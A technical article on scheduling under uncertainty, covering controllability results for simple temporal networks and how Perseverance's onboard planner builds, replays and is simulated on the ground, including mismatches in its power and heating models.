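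Passing the test shows that a safe strategy exists, but the executive still needs a form of the plan that it can run quickly. For years researchers had only an informal argument that the dispatchable form for uncertain durations would work in real time. Hunsberger and Posenato proved that it does in *Foundations of Dispatchability for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (2024). That year they also published a fast method for finding the smallest such form, but later discovered that it kept too few of the conditional waits, because they had assumed that one wait per uncertain activity would serve every later event. *A Better Algorithm for Converting an STNU into Minimal Dispatchable Form* (2025) gives their corrected method, whose running time is the last in this table.

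| Task | Worst-case running time, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Check consistency | mn |
| Find the smallest dispatchable form when the executive controls all durations | mn + n² log n |
| Check dynamic controllability | mn + k²n + kn log n |
| Find a dispatchable form with uncertain durations | mn + kn² + n² log n |
| Find the smallest such form | mn + kn² + n² log n |

When a plan fails the test, operators need to know which constraint to change, but earlier tests reported only that the plan was not controllable. *Recent algorithmic advances*, by Hunsberger and Posenato, also gives an algorithm that returns the conflicting constraints in the same worst-case time as the test itself. The conflict corresponds to a special kind of negative cycle. This cycle may pass through the same arrows so many times that writing it out in full would be impractical, so the algorithm stores the repeated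 parts only once.

Work from 2026 has moved on to repairing plans that are not controllable. In *Computational Complexity of Repair Problems on Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, Li, Maris and colleagues (2026) study how to restore controllability by changing the bounds on uncertain durations. In several settings, they find this no harder than checking controllability. In *Centralized and Distributed Approaches for Restoring the Weak Controllability*, Sumic, Vidal and colleagues (2026) study plans that several agents share. They turn each negative cycle into a linear constraint and use standard optimization methods to find new bounds. However, narrower bounds help only if the activity stays within them. A team can enforce a maximum by stopping a drive after two hours, but it cannot make a rover reach a distant rock sooner by editing the plan.

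### What the ground can forecast

The three-activity sol from the first section shows what operators get from a flexible plan. Take the actual durations in that example (50, 85 and 35 minutes) as the shortest possible, and the forecasts plus their margins (75, 125 and 50 minutes) as the longest. If each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, the ground can forecast these ranges:

| Activity | Start | End |
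|---|---|---|
| Science before the drive | 10:30 | 11:20 to 11:45 |
| Drive | 11:20 to 11:45 | 12:45 to 13:50 |
| Images after the drive | 12:45 to 13:50 | 13:20 to 14:40 |

Operators know the order of the activities and can be sure that the work will finish before the relay pass at 15:00. They do not know exactly when each activity will happen, and the range of possible finish times widens from one to the next, from 25 minutes for the first to 80 minutes for the last. If they need the final images at a particular time of day, they can narrow the window for taking them, but the rover may then have to sit idle until it opens.

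The flexible plan also has to reserve as much time as the fixed one. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) proves a version of this for factory jobs with uncertain task times. If every job gets the same allowance, guaranteeing every deadline requires an allowance as large as the greatest total overrun possible in any one job. A smaller allowance fails if every task in that job takes its maximum time. On the example sol, the activities take between 170 and 250 minutes, so a plan that guarantees completion must reserve 80 minutes beyond the shortest total. Flexible execution lets the rover use any of those 80 minutes that turn out to be spare, but operators cannot promise them to another activity in advance.

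The bounds also do not show how likely each time is. The last images may start at 12:45 or 13:50, and the network does not distinguish a routine outcome from one that requires two rare delays. Some researchers have attached probabilities to the durations, which lets operators calculate the plan's chance of success, provided they have enough data to estimate those probabilities.

A larger omission is energy. A simple temporal network limits the difference between two times, but battery charge depends on which activities have run so far and how much power each drew. Two heaters may each be allowed to run between 10:00 and 11:00, even though the battery can supply only one at a time. The planner can add a rule that keeps them apart, but this makes the schedule less flexible. Operators who simulate only the earliest and latest schedules may miss the lowest charge, because it can occur when one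 activity runs early and another runs late, so that they overlap.

Heating is also difficult to model because its duration depends on the time of day. The network's bounds are constants, so if a motor takes 40 minutes to warm at 8:00 and 10 minutes at noon, and heating may start at any time in between, the planner must enter 10 to 40 minutes. The forecast then allows for a 40-minute warm-up even at noon. Curiosity's seasonal heating tables are pessimistic in much the same way. Splitting the morning into shorter periods would tighten the bounds but would bring back the either-or choices that make the network hard to solve.

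Failures change which activities take place as well as when. If a drive stops early, the rover may need to photograph an obstacle instead of the planned target. Researchers model this with conditional networks, where the result of an observation determines which later events apply. Cairo (2016), in *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete*, shows that checking such a plan is at least as hard as the NP-hard scheduling choices above, and probably harder. A planner therefore cannot expect to check every large plan with many branches in a reasonable time, but it can check a few important branches or leave failures to a separate response.

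The guarantee depends on the bounds that people enter. Remote Agent's engineers wrongly assumed a 20-minute limit for turns. A controllability test would have used that limit without checking it, so a plan that was bound to fail could have passed. Wider bounds make such a failure less likely, but they also widen the range of forecast times and may leave no controllable plan. If the team instead stops each activity at its maximum duration, the schedule holds, but a drive may end before the rover reaches its target.

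## How does an onboard scheduler decide, and can its decisions be reproduced?

Perseverance's Onboard Planner gives each activity a single predicted duration and makes a new schedule when the sol departs too far from the prediction. It does not guarantee dynamic controllability, the property that an executive can meet every constraint however long the activities take. Testing for this property requires the shortest and longest duration of each activity, and *Analyzing the effectiveness of rescheduling and Flexible Execution methods to address uncertainty* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2021) reports that no such bounds were available. Operators therefore can't read guaranteed time ranges off the plan. But the planner builds every schedule by the same short procedure, which people on the ground can follow and rerun.

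### The plan file

The ground team sends up a plan file instead of the master sequence that earlier rovers used. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) describes its contents. For the plan as a whole, the team enters the handover time, the name of the next plan file, the battery charge to leave at handover, and a limit on new data. For each activity, it enters a priority, a predicted duration, one or more ranges of allowed start times, and a cutoff time after which the software aborts the activity. The file also lists the rates at which the activity uses energy and produces data, its peak power, and the parts of the rover that must be warm.

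To keep two activities apart, the team gives both the same marker, called a resource bit. The team decides what each marker stands for, which might be the camera mast or heavy use of the computer, and the planner only ensures that activities with the same marker never overlap. An activity can also depend on the outcome of another. For instance, taking pictures of the rover's new surroundings may require that the drive has finished.

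Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* that operators can supply up to 100 activities, but the planner works with only a limited number at a time. The rest wait in a "hopper", and the planner brings them in by priority as earlier activities finish. In one test, the engineers lowered the limit to 10 and loaded 20 activities, and the first schedule contained only the 10 with the highest priority. An activity can therefore be missing from a schedule because the planner has not yet brought it in from the hopper.

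### Placing one activity

*The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) lays out the scheduling procedure as a flowchart. The planner reads the rover's current state and puts in the communication windows, which it cannot move, and any activities it has already committed to. It then takes the remaining activities one at a time, in the priority order the ground team set.

For each activity, the planner keeps a list of possible start times, called valid intervals. The list begins as the allowed range in the plan file, and the planner shortens it by checking one timeline after another. A timeline is a forecast, across the whole schedule, of a single state or resource, such as the battery's charge, the total power draw, or which resource bits are in use. To test a start time, the planner temporarily adds the activity to the timeline and checks whether this breaks a limit. It does this only when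 the timeline changes, since the result stays the same in between.

Suppose the team wants 30 minutes of images to go out on a relay pass at 13:00, so it lets the imaging start at any time from 10:00 to 12:30. The planner has already scheduled a rock measurement that uses the mast from 11:00 to 12:20.

| Check | Start times it removes | Start times left |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed range in the plan file | none | 10:00 to 12:30 |
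| The rock measurement is using the mast | between 10:30 and 12:20 | 10:00 to 10:30, 12:20 to 12:30 |
| Motor heating keeps power draw near its limit until 10:20 | before 10:20 | 10:20 to 10:30, 12:20 to 12:30 |
| With earlier images, the battery would fall below its minimum during the rock measurement | 10:20 to 10:30 | 12:20 to 12:30 |

The planner picks the earliest time left, 12:20, adds the images to every timeline, and moves on to the next activity. If no start time had been left, it would have omitted the images from this schedule.

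The planner places each activity without checking whether it leaves room for those still to be placed. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) explains that the planner also does not backtrack, meaning that it never moves or deletes an activity it has placed. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm. The restriction applies only within a single planning run, and the next run reconsiders every activity the planner has not yet committed to. An activity that did not fit in the 10:00 run may therefore fit in the 11:00 run.

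The battery's charge takes the most work to check. A power draw ends when the activity ends, but energy used at 10:00 is missing from the battery for hours afterwards, so adding one activity can change the forecast at every later point. The planner may have to recalculate the forecast for many possible start times for each activity. Rabideau and Benowitz conclude that in the worst case the work grows with the cube of the number of activities, so a plan with twice as many could take eight times as long. This is why the planner leaves some activities in the hopper.

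### Heating and sleep

Heating times change through the day, so the Onboard Planner divides the day into blocks and treats the temperature within each block as constant. Gaines gives 15 minutes as an example block length, while Parjan and Gaines describe 10-minute blocks. For each block, the planner looks up the heating time and energy in a table from the ground, and checks the heating and the activity as one long activity.

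The planner copes with the either-or choices that the blocks create by taking the earliest start that works instead of comparing combinations.

*Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) briefly mentions another problem in an early version. To have a motor ready at 10:00, the software must calculate when to start heating it, but how long the heating takes depends on when it starts. The first design found the start time by successive approximation. The team replaced this with an inverted table in which the software looks up the start time directly. The lookup always finishes and takes the same time on every call.

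The planner can also keep a motor warm between two activities instead of heating it twice, and some heaters can run while the rover sleeps. At some hours a part may be too cold to heat sufficiently, or warm enough already. Gaines calls thermal management "by far the most complicated part" of the software.

The planner saves energy mainly by keeping the rover asleep, because the computer drains the battery faster than the generator can charge it when the rover is awake. It starts with a plan in which the rover sleeps the whole time. For each activity, it finds the earliest time that the other constraints allow and tries to add or lengthen an awake period there. If the battery cannot support that, it looks for room in an existing awake period. If there is none, it looks for another time to fit a new awake period just long enough for the activity. If operators have set an upper limit on the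 battery's charge, the planner finishes by adding awake time to keep the charge below that limit.

### When the planner runs again

Reich and Chien list the events that start a new planning run:

- a new plan begins, or the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, or the software aborts it or refuses to start it;
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount;
- a timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake.

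Each planner run takes time, so the rover needs something to do in the meantime, and any new activity scheduled for the moment the run began would be late by the time it finished. The team therefore uses a commit window, a short period at the start of each run during which the rover keeps following the old schedule. The planner may schedule new activities only for times after the window closes.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had completed 10,688 runs over 656 sols by 25 September 2025, or about 16 a sol. Reich and Chien report that the number ranges from 5 to 55 a sol, depending on events. In the first year, a run took 6 seconds on average.

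### Moving activities without a new schedule

Between planning runs, the executive, called the Plan Controller, checks the rover's state about once a second and can still change when activities start. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the Plan Controller starts it early. If an activity is due but cannot start yet, perhaps because the previous one is still running or a motor is too cold, the Plan Controller delays it and extends the heating if necessary. If the delay gets too long, it vetoes the activity, which triggers a new planning run.

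Pulling matters because activities usually end early. Agrawal and colleagues note that activities on Curiosity took, on average, 28 percent less time than predicted. The rover's planners chose durations long enough that an overrun would cancel the next activity in fewer than one plan in a hundred.

Unlike Remote Agent's executive, the Plan Controller does not work from a dispatchable plan, so a push that looks harmless can leave too little time for an activity later in the sol. Fixing this requires a new schedule.

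### How a slow computer shaped the design

The planner shares a 133-megahertz processor with about 90 other software tasks. In the original design, it would have run every 6 minutes and spent up to 3.5 of them computing. To keep it from blocking other software, the engineers had to give it the lowest priority or close to it, but then other tasks would keep interrupting it and delay each schedule.

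Agrawal and colleagues used a mathematical model, synthetic plans and plans expected for the rover to compare this design with the alternatives. They divided the time lost after an activity ends early into the wait for the next planning run to begin and the wait for it to finish. A fixed cycle involves both waits. In the original design, if an activity ended just after a run began, the rover would have waited almost 6 minutes for the next run and up to 3.5 minutes more for its result. Event-driven rescheduling starts a run as soon as the activity ends, so only the second wait remains. Flexible execution can avoid the second wait too, because the executive starts the next activity within about a second if no run is in progress. If a run is in progress and finishes before its commit window closes, the executive can use the rest of the window.

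*Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and colleagues, 2018) had tested these methods on activities that end early. The 2021 study added activities that run long. It also found that the model did not accurately predict the lost time for the rover's own plans, and traced the error to three features of those plans by removing each in turn. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for the minutes saved.

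The study influenced the flight software, which combines event-driven rescheduling with flexible execution. Because the planner runs less often, it could take priority over the task that steers the rover during autonomous drives. It now finishes sooner and only occasionally delays a drive. A separate throttle prevents a burst of events from triggering back-to-back runs. Sixteen runs of 6 seconds take about a minute and a half per sol, whereas the original design might have spent more than half of the rover's time awake on planning.

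### The same inputs give the same schedule

The procedure for a single run can be written as a function:

S = f(P, θ, x, t)

The rover's scheduler computes a schedule S from four inputs: the plan file P, the stored settings and tables θ, the measured state x and the time of the call t. The settings and tables are stored on the rover and include values such as the minimum battery charge and the heating times. The measured state includes the battery charge, the temperatures, the outcomes of earlier activities and the activities now running. A schedule is reproducible if anyone who runs the same code with the same four inputs gets the same schedule.

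No step in the published procedure depends on chance, so the algorithm is deterministic. The ground team fixes the order, the timelines determine the valid intervals, and the planner takes the earliest time. Yet in *Mission Systems Engineering*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), who helped to build the ground side of Simple Planner, discuss how to validate a "non-deterministic system".

The two descriptions apply to different things. The function above describes one planning run, whereas Hazelrig and colleagues are concerned with a whole sol as it looks from Earth before it begins. At that point the team knows P and θ but can only estimate x. It does not know t either, since many runs begin when an activity ends early, ends late or fails. Each run also affects the next. If w stands for everything that the schedule does not control, such as the terrain, the weather and how long a camera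 takes to focus, then the state at the next run is

x(next) = g(x, S, w)

The team could forecast every schedule in the sol only if it knew w in advance. Reich and Chien name five quantities that can change a schedule's structure: how long activities take, whether they succeed, how warm the hardware is, and how much energy and time remain. Even if each of 16 runs had only two possible outcomes, a sol would have 65,536 possible sequences of outcomes. "Unpredictable" would be a more exact word than "non-deterministic", because the uncertainty comes from conditions on Mars rather than from the software.

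The flight software uses a commit window of fixed length, which keeps the list of inputs short. Engineers had built a model that estimated how long the next planning run would take, partly from the duration of the previous run, so that the software could adjust the window to fit. Reich and Chien say the benefit did not justify the extra software and testing. With an adjustable window, the schedule could have depended on how busy the computer had been an hour earlier, and anyone reproducing it would have needed that information too.

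### Four minutes late

A deterministic scheduler can still produce very different schedules from similar inputs. For example, the planner placed the images at 12:20, right after the rock measurement. They need 30 minutes and must finish before the relay pass at 13:00, so they can start no later than 12:30. Suppose the measurement runs late and the Plan Controller may push the images back as far as 12:30.

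| | Measurement ends at 12:28 | Measurement ends at 12:32 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 12:28 to 12:58 | dropped, since they would end at 13:02 |
| Relay pass at 13:00 | carries the images | has no images to carry |
| Energy used for the images | about 100 watt-hours | none |
| Next planning run | starts with a lower charge | starts with a higher charge and may find room for something else |

The two cases differ by 4 minutes in a measurement that lasts about an hour and a half, an error of under 5 percent that the ground team could not expect to rule out. A larger difference can matter less. If the measurement ended at 12:21 instead of 12:29, the images would just start 8 minutes earlier. The schedule changes gradually until an activity reaches a limit, and then it changes abruptly. The average duration is a poor guide here because the forecast depends on how likely the measurement is to end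 after 12:30.

Parjan and Gaines produced the same kind of jump on purpose. They built a chain of four activities, A to D, and let B run so long that C could no longer fit before its cutoff. If the plan file required C to have finished before D could run, the planner dropped D as well. If D could run once C had either finished or failed to be scheduled, D ran normally. B's overrun therefore removed either one later activity or two, depending on how the operators had written D's dependency.

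Heating creates similar limits. If the planner moves an activity across the boundary between two blocks, the warm-up time changes abruptly, and a colder block may delay the start past the end of its allowed range. Hazelrig and colleagues describe "nuisance" cases in flight where a heated activity dropped out because the predicted heating made its start too late.

### Replaying a decision from flight data

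When an activity is missing from the schedule, operators want to know which limit kept it out. The rover could send back every step of every planning run, but a single run goes through many partial schedules, and the record would take up downlink capacity needed for science data. Reich and Chien describe a compromise in which the rover sends a summary with the complete schedule, the status of each activity, and the conditions at the start and end of the run. On the ground, a diagnostic tool, test_gen, reruns the scheduling code from those starting conditions.

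The tool provides a full trace of the steps and rebuilds the timelines for energy, peak power and claimed resources. Because the algorithm is deterministic, the tool can recompute the intermediate steps from the inputs, so the rover does not have to transmit them. In the example of the late measurement, a trace from the morning would show valid start times for the images from 12:20 to 12:30, and a trace from 12:32 would show none. An engineer could then change the end of the measurement to 12:28 and rerun the code to confirm that the images would have been scheduled if the measurement had ended 4 minutes earlier.

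A replay is much easier to get right than a forecast. A forecast for the afternoon starts from a predicted state, which depends on how the morning was predicted to go, so errors accumulate. Each replay starts from a state that the rover recorded, so engineers can examine the fourteenth run of a sol without first reproducing the thirteen before it.

A replay must use the inputs that the planner used, even if they were wrong. An engineer who replayed Remote Agent's last day with the true state of the ion engine, rather than the false one in the program's record, might have blamed the code for the different result. On Perseverance, if the replayed schedule matches the downlinked one, that is good evidence that the engineers have the right inputs. If it doesn't, they look for a difference in the files, settings or code.

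Rerunning the scheduler does not explain everything that happened during the sol, because the Plan Controller also makes decisions between planning runs. The rover reports when each activity started and ended, but to find out why one began 7 minutes late, engineers also need to know what the Plan Controller was waiting for, such as a motor to warm up.

### What greedy search costs

Rabideau and Benowitz give a simple case in which the Onboard Planner fails to find a schedule that exists. Activities A and B cannot overlap. A can run at any time, but B must start at the beginning of the plan. If A has the higher priority, the planner gives A the earliest time, which is the only time B can run, and then drops B. A planner that could backtrack would move A and schedule both. The Onboard Planner schedules both only if the ground team ranks B above A.

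The design therefore leaves operators on Earth to choose the priority order. They must rank an activity below any other that it depends on, or the planner will try to place it too soon and fail to schedule it. Rabideau and Benowitz considered letting the rover work out these dependencies itself, but this could have overridden the order that the operators intended. Gaines expected a ground tool to find the best order before each plan was sent to the rover. But the same order has to serve every planning run, and Gaines, Chien and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one is hard because the planner may run in many different circumstances. Even the best order for the forecast sol may cause the planner to drop an activity if the actual sol differs.

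In return, the planner always finishes, and quickly. Reich and Chien report that the team proved this by showing that the input limits the work in every part of the algorithm. The team aimed for runs of less than 30 seconds, with 60 as the upper estimate. Remote Agent's planner, which did backtrack, needed about an hour for each plan. The comparison is rough because Remote Agent's planner had a slower processor and solved a different problem, but a rover that replans 16 times a sol could not wait an hour for each plan.

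Greedy search also makes decisions easier to trace. If the images are missing from a schedule, the cause is either the limits on the images themselves or something the planner placed before them. Lower-priority activities cannot be the cause unless they were already running or committed when the run began. An engineer can read down the trace to find where the last valid start time disappeared. With a planner that backtracks, the cause might be any activity, including one that the planner placed and later removed.

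Starting an activity as early as possible can also use more energy for heating. Hazelrig and colleagues found that experienced operators expected the rover to make smarter choices about heating and time awake than it does. They trained operators to expect activities to start as early as allowed about nine times out of ten. They also built a ground tool that narrows the range of allowed start times if a later start would save energy.

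## How do teams run the onboard planner on the ground, and where does the copy go wrong?

Engineers can replay the Onboard Planner's past decisions because the rover recorded the inputs. The people planning the next sol have no such record, but on every shift they run copies of the planner to forecast the sol and check the plan file before uplink. Once the data come back, they use related tools to reconstruct what the rover did. The copies use the same scheduling method as the rover, so a wrong forecast usually comes from the inputs or from the heat and power models around the scheduler.

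### One plan through the ground tools

Scientists and engineers build the plan in COCPIT, a web application that lets them edit the same timeline at once. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that the application calculates each activity's duration from a formula, which for a set of images might depend on the resolution and the number of frames. It keeps the plan's time limits and dependencies in a temporal constraint network, the kind of graph Remote Agent used for its flexible plans, and warns the team if they contradict each other. For example, it warns them if someone lengthens the drive so much that the pictures after it no longer fit before the decisional pass.

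COCPIT then sends the plan to Copilot, a scheduler that runs on the ground. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau et al., 2021) reports that Copilot uses the same core algorithm as the onboard scheduler. It can also simulate execution to predict what the onboard scheduler will do with a plan. The team has used Copilot since the landing in February 2021. At first, operators set every start time, and Copilot only scheduled the heating and awake periods around them. Copilot now also writes the plan file for the rover. If Copilot has to omit an activity, a companion tool named Crosscheck shows which constraints kept the activity out, while the team can still change the plan.

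The next tool, SSim (Surface Simulation), runs actual modules of the flight software. According to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025), it checks that the plan file is valid, makes a schedule from it, and simulates the sol, including any rescheduling. Its output has the same form as the rover's own data, so operators can view simulated and real schedules in the same display. SSim also simulates a reconstruction of the rover's surroundings, according to JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025).

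A simulation needs a starting state, and the team never has a current one. Suppose the latest data come from a relay pass at 16:00 and the new plan takes over at 10:00 the next morning. The telemetry gives the battery charge at 16:00 and the rover's own schedule for the remaining hours, but the team has to model the 18 hours in between. Deliz and colleagues describe the same problem with data volume. COCPIT enters the measured value at the right moment in an earlier plan, then models forward through any later plans to the one the team is writing. Each measurement removes the error built up so far, but new error accumulates during the 18 hours before the new plan starts.

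On earlier missions, the team could tell what had happened during a sol, and when, from the plan it had sent. With the Onboard Planner, both the contents and the timing of the schedule can differ greatly from the ground version. A tool named AutoRML therefore copies the plan and changes the times to match the latest schedule from the rover. Engineers use this "as-run plan" to interpret the telemetry and to calculate how much power the rover should have drawn. SSim begins its next simulation from the last known schedule. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that a specialist called the OBP Chair was responsible for producing the as-run plan for about the first six months.

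In August 2023, the team rehearsed the whole loop by planning a sol, running the plan on a nearly identical rover on Earth, and using that rover's data to plan the next sol.

### The inputs available for each use

Forecasting, checking and reconstruction need different things from a copy, and only reconstruction can have the true inputs.

| Use | Starting state | Events during the sol |
|---|---|---|
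| Forecasting what the rover will do | estimated from the last telemetry | assumed |
| Checking the plan file before uplink | estimated from the last telemetry | assumed |
| Reconstructing what the rover did | recorded | recorded, as far as the telemetry goes |

A simulation can catch command errors even when its forecast is wrong. For example, an activity that calls a sequence nobody has sent to the rover will fail whether the sol is warm or cold, so simulating either case will reveal the mistake. The team relies heavily on these checks. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the team listed any SSim problem that left a gap in command checking among its reasons for going back to the master sequence.

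Checks can still miss faults that appear only under unusual conditions. In one case that Waldram describes, the team took the unusual step of activating a plan through a relay orbiter, and the rover rejected the plan file because of a flaw in the flight software. A simulation that starts every plan in the normal way would not expose such a flaw. A copy that runs the real flight code has the same bugs as the rover, so both will produce the same wrong result, and someone has to notice the error.

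Reconstruction can also expose failing hardware. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, point out that when telemetry from a sequenced spacecraft matches the prediction, operators have good evidence that all is well. An onboard planner weakens this test. A mismatch may only mean that the planner chose a different schedule, and the planner may reschedule around a degrading part so that the activities all appear to succeed.

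The as-run plan helps with both. If the battery ends a sol 5 percent lower than forecast, power engineers can recalculate the expected charge using the actual activity times. If the result matches the telemetry, the shortfall came from the rover following a different schedule. If the 5 percent gap remains, they have to look for a fault in the power model or the hardware.

### Where the ground copy differs from the rover

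Connell and colleagues list several differences between the ground tools and the flight system, most of which they consider unavoidable.

| | On the rover | On the ground | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | an estimate updated on board | a prediction | an activity fits in one schedule and not in the other |
| Temperature | sensor readings | predictions only | heating starts at the wrong time or lasts too long |
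| Rescheduling | starts when real activities end early or late, among other events | uses different triggers because durations do not match | planning runs happen at different times, from different states |
| Processing around the scheduler | limited by the flight computer | more steps before and after scheduling | the ground schedule includes a change that the rover does not make |

The last row matters because the rover receives the plan file rather than Copilot's finished schedule. A constraint that Copilot adds can go into the file and apply to the rover too, but the rover will not repeat a change that Copilot makes only to the schedule.

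The difference in triggers can change which activities are scheduled in a sol, even when the simulation's total working time is about right. Suppose an observation predicted to take 60 minutes takes 45 on Mars. The early finish starts a planning run, and the planner may find room for an activity that did not fit before. If the observation takes the full hour in the simulation, that run never happens there. A later simulated run may schedule the activity, unless its allowed start times have passed by then.

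Heating has caused the most problems. Waldram reviewed the mission's formal anomaly reports from October 2023 to early 2025 and found that 25 of the 159 were related to Simple Planner. Six of the 25 involved activities that failed. He attributes three and a half of these failures to flaws in the heating data that the ground team prepares for the planner, one and a half to the flight software, and one to how people used a ground tool. New scripts produce the heating data, but people still have to review the output by hand, so mistakes are still possible.

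A better copy of the planner would not necessarily catch this kind of mistake. If a table gives 20 minutes of heating for a motor that needs 35, and SSim uses the same table, the simulated motor will be ready on time. The rover will make the same schedule as the simulation, and the team will find the error only when a sensor on Mars shows that the motor is still cold.

Hazelrig and colleagues write that the limits of the flight computer and hardware forced engineers to use several workarounds for heating. The workarounds reduced the planner's margins, sometimes below zero. Operators cannot see these workarounds in their tools, so the rover sometimes seems to break the laws of physics.

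Power modeling has a similar problem. In March 2025 the mission was using three power models, and Hazelrig and colleagues said nobody had yet reconciled them. COCPIT sends its list of power loads to a program named MMPAT, which calculates the starting, lowest and final charge and the highest current. Copilot also models power when it builds a schedule. If two models differ by a few percent near the minimum charge, a plan can pass in one and lose an activity in the other. Waldram lists inconsistent power models among the causes of the 25 reports.

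### From a wrong battery forecast to a wrong schedule

Waldram reports that the ground model predicts deeper dips in the battery's charge than the rover experiences. Hazelrig and colleagues attribute much of the difference to idle time that the model still includes.

The rover's battery holds 2,000 watt-hours. It drains at 50 watts when the rover is awake and idle, and charges at 80 watts when the rover sleeps. The ground model keeps the rover awake between activities for a total of two hours, but on Mars the activities end early and the rover sleeps for those two hours instead. The 130-watt difference over two hours leaves the battery with 260 watt-hours more than the model predicted, or 13 percent of its capacity.

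| | Ground forecast | On Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at 17:00, when the rover goes to sleep | 44% | 57% |
| Charge if the team adds an observation that uses 100 watt-hours | 39%, below the 40% minimum | 52% |
| Time when the battery is full | 7:00 | 3:45 |
| Energy the battery cannot store before 7:00 | none | 260 watt-hours |

The team sees the 39 percent and removes the observation from the plan. The rover then has to get rid of more than twice the energy the observation needed. It has an accurate reading of its charge at 17:00, but it can't add the observation back because it can only schedule activities in the plan file.

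The forecast schedule is now wrong as well, because it has the rover asleep for a part of the early morning when the planner on Mars keeps it awake to hold the charge below its limit of 99.999 percent. Waldram notes that staying awake also drains the battery more than burning off the surplus in resistors would. The next plan may therefore start with less charge than a full battery would suggest.

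If the battery would not have filled by morning, the extra 13 percent carries over to the next plan instead of being lost. Parjan and Gaines found that during the planner's first months, the rover had to discard about 20 percent of the energy it saved.

Waldram suggests three remedies: reconcile the power models, let the battery run lower so that it takes longer to fill, and send more optional activities, which the rover runs only if it has the time and energy. The team already leaves optional activities out of the ground power model. Hazelrig and colleagues list this practice under "Lie", and say that these activities tend to run even when the ground model predicts too little energy for them. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully.

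The power forecast includes idle time that the rover mostly avoids, which makes the predicted charge too low. It also omits activities that the rover nearly always carries out, which makes the predicted charge too high. On a sol when these errors cancel out, the forecast will look accurate even though it is wrong about what the rover did.

### Simulating one likely sol instead of many

The team once planned to deal with uncertainty by simulating each sol many times. In 2022 Gaines and colleagues described a prototype Monte Carlo tool that ran the scheduler repeatedly with varied outcomes to show how a plan might unfold. The team could also use it to choose the priority order. A second prototype displayed the range of results. The mission had not decided whether to use either tool.

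The original idea, which Hazelrig and colleagues describe as "Simulate the Multiverse", was to run the plan file through its possible outcomes and change the plan to prevent the bad ones before approving it. By March 2025, the team was instead simulating the most likely sol, approving the plan, and reacting to problems when they occurred.

Their main reason is that a real plan has far fewer plausible outcomes than the software would allow. The mission limits how complex a plan can be and which activities may run in parallel. Most cameras work in daylight, which limits when they can run. Three instruments share the mast and its heating, and three share the turret at the end of the arm, so few of these can run at once. The team also commits not to drive blind at midnight, which makes heating the wheels much simpler. Hazelrig and colleagues say these limits are generally enough to tell how the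 sol will go, even if the order of some activities changes.

They also argue that the team has no time to write plans with very different endings, so operators will not come back after a drive sol to find that the rover drilled a rock instead. This is a good reason to expect a forecast to get the kind of activity right, but a weaker reason to trust its figures for the battery charge or the rover's exact position, which can vary a great deal between sols of the same kind.

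The most likely sol can also be less likely than it sounds. Suppose a plan has 20 activities, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious problem. The most likely outcome is that all 20 go well, but the chance of this is 82 percent, so about 18 percent of sols will include at least one problem that the simulation did not show. The team would need about 300 random runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a particular one of these problems.

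Three hundred detailed runs would be hard to fit into a planning shift of about six hours. The mission's high-fidelity software-test simulator runs six to eight times faster than real time, so a full sol takes three or four hours unless it skips idle periods. Computers could do the runs in parallel, but people would still have to read the results and decide which unlikely problems justify changing the plan.

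The team guards against common problems with rules that apply to every plan. Chien describes one for activities that need heating and have less than 15 minutes of flexibility in their start time. COCPIT adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier, which forces the rover to wake and start heating sooner. Suppose an instrument must start between 10:00 and 10:10, and the team expects heating to take 40 minutes, starting at 9:20. If it takes 55 minutes, the instrument is ready at 10:15, too late to start. With the helper, heating starts at 9:00, so the instrument is ready by 10:00 even if heating takes 60 minutes because the earlier hour is colder.

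Another rule protects drives. If a drive has to start by 13:00 and the images before it need 5 minutes of cleanup, the team can set a cutoff of 12:55 for the images. Otherwise a long imaging session could delay the drive until it no longer fits. These rules and the other protections each cover a problem that a single likely run would miss:

| Problem | Protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware is colder than predicted | helper activity starts the heating early | extra energy on every sol that uses it |
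| An activity runs long before a drive | cutoff for the earlier activity | that activity may be incomplete |
| An activity fails or drops out | later activities may run anyway, if their dependencies allow it | activities that need its result are still lost |
| The battery drains too fast during a drive | the drive's own commands can end it | the rover stops short of its goal |
| A part of the rover slowly gets weaker | comparison of the as-run plan with the models | the team may notice only after many sols |

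For the first four problems, the protection prevents or limits the loss, so the team doesn't have to predict which sol will have the problem. But the rules apply even when the risk is low. Chien remarks that with a model of how likely activities are to run long, the ground tools could warn operators about the plans most at risk. This would restore part of what the team lost by giving up the Monte Carlo tool, with far fewer resources.

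The anomaly record somewhat supports the team's choice. Waldram says that far more of the 25 reports concern problems that people or SSim caught on the ground than problems on the rover. Hundreds of runs with randomly varied durations would probably not have prevented most of the six activity failures, because every run would have used the same faulty heating data. But nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same plans, so it is unclear how many shortened drives or missed observations a larger set of runs would have predicted.

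Teams also need time to react to problems. Perseverance usually gives them that time, because it can wait safely for the next plan and try again. Engineers are still developing Monte Carlo forecasts for probes that fly past their target only once and can't retry.

### Copies on other missions

Remote Agent's operators also ran an identical copy of their planner, and in 1999 a difference between two input files produced a plan they had not rehearsed. Perseverance's team has reduced this risk by loading SSim with data from the rover's own flight software. The simulation can then start with the rover's actual settings, even if they differ from what the team believes.

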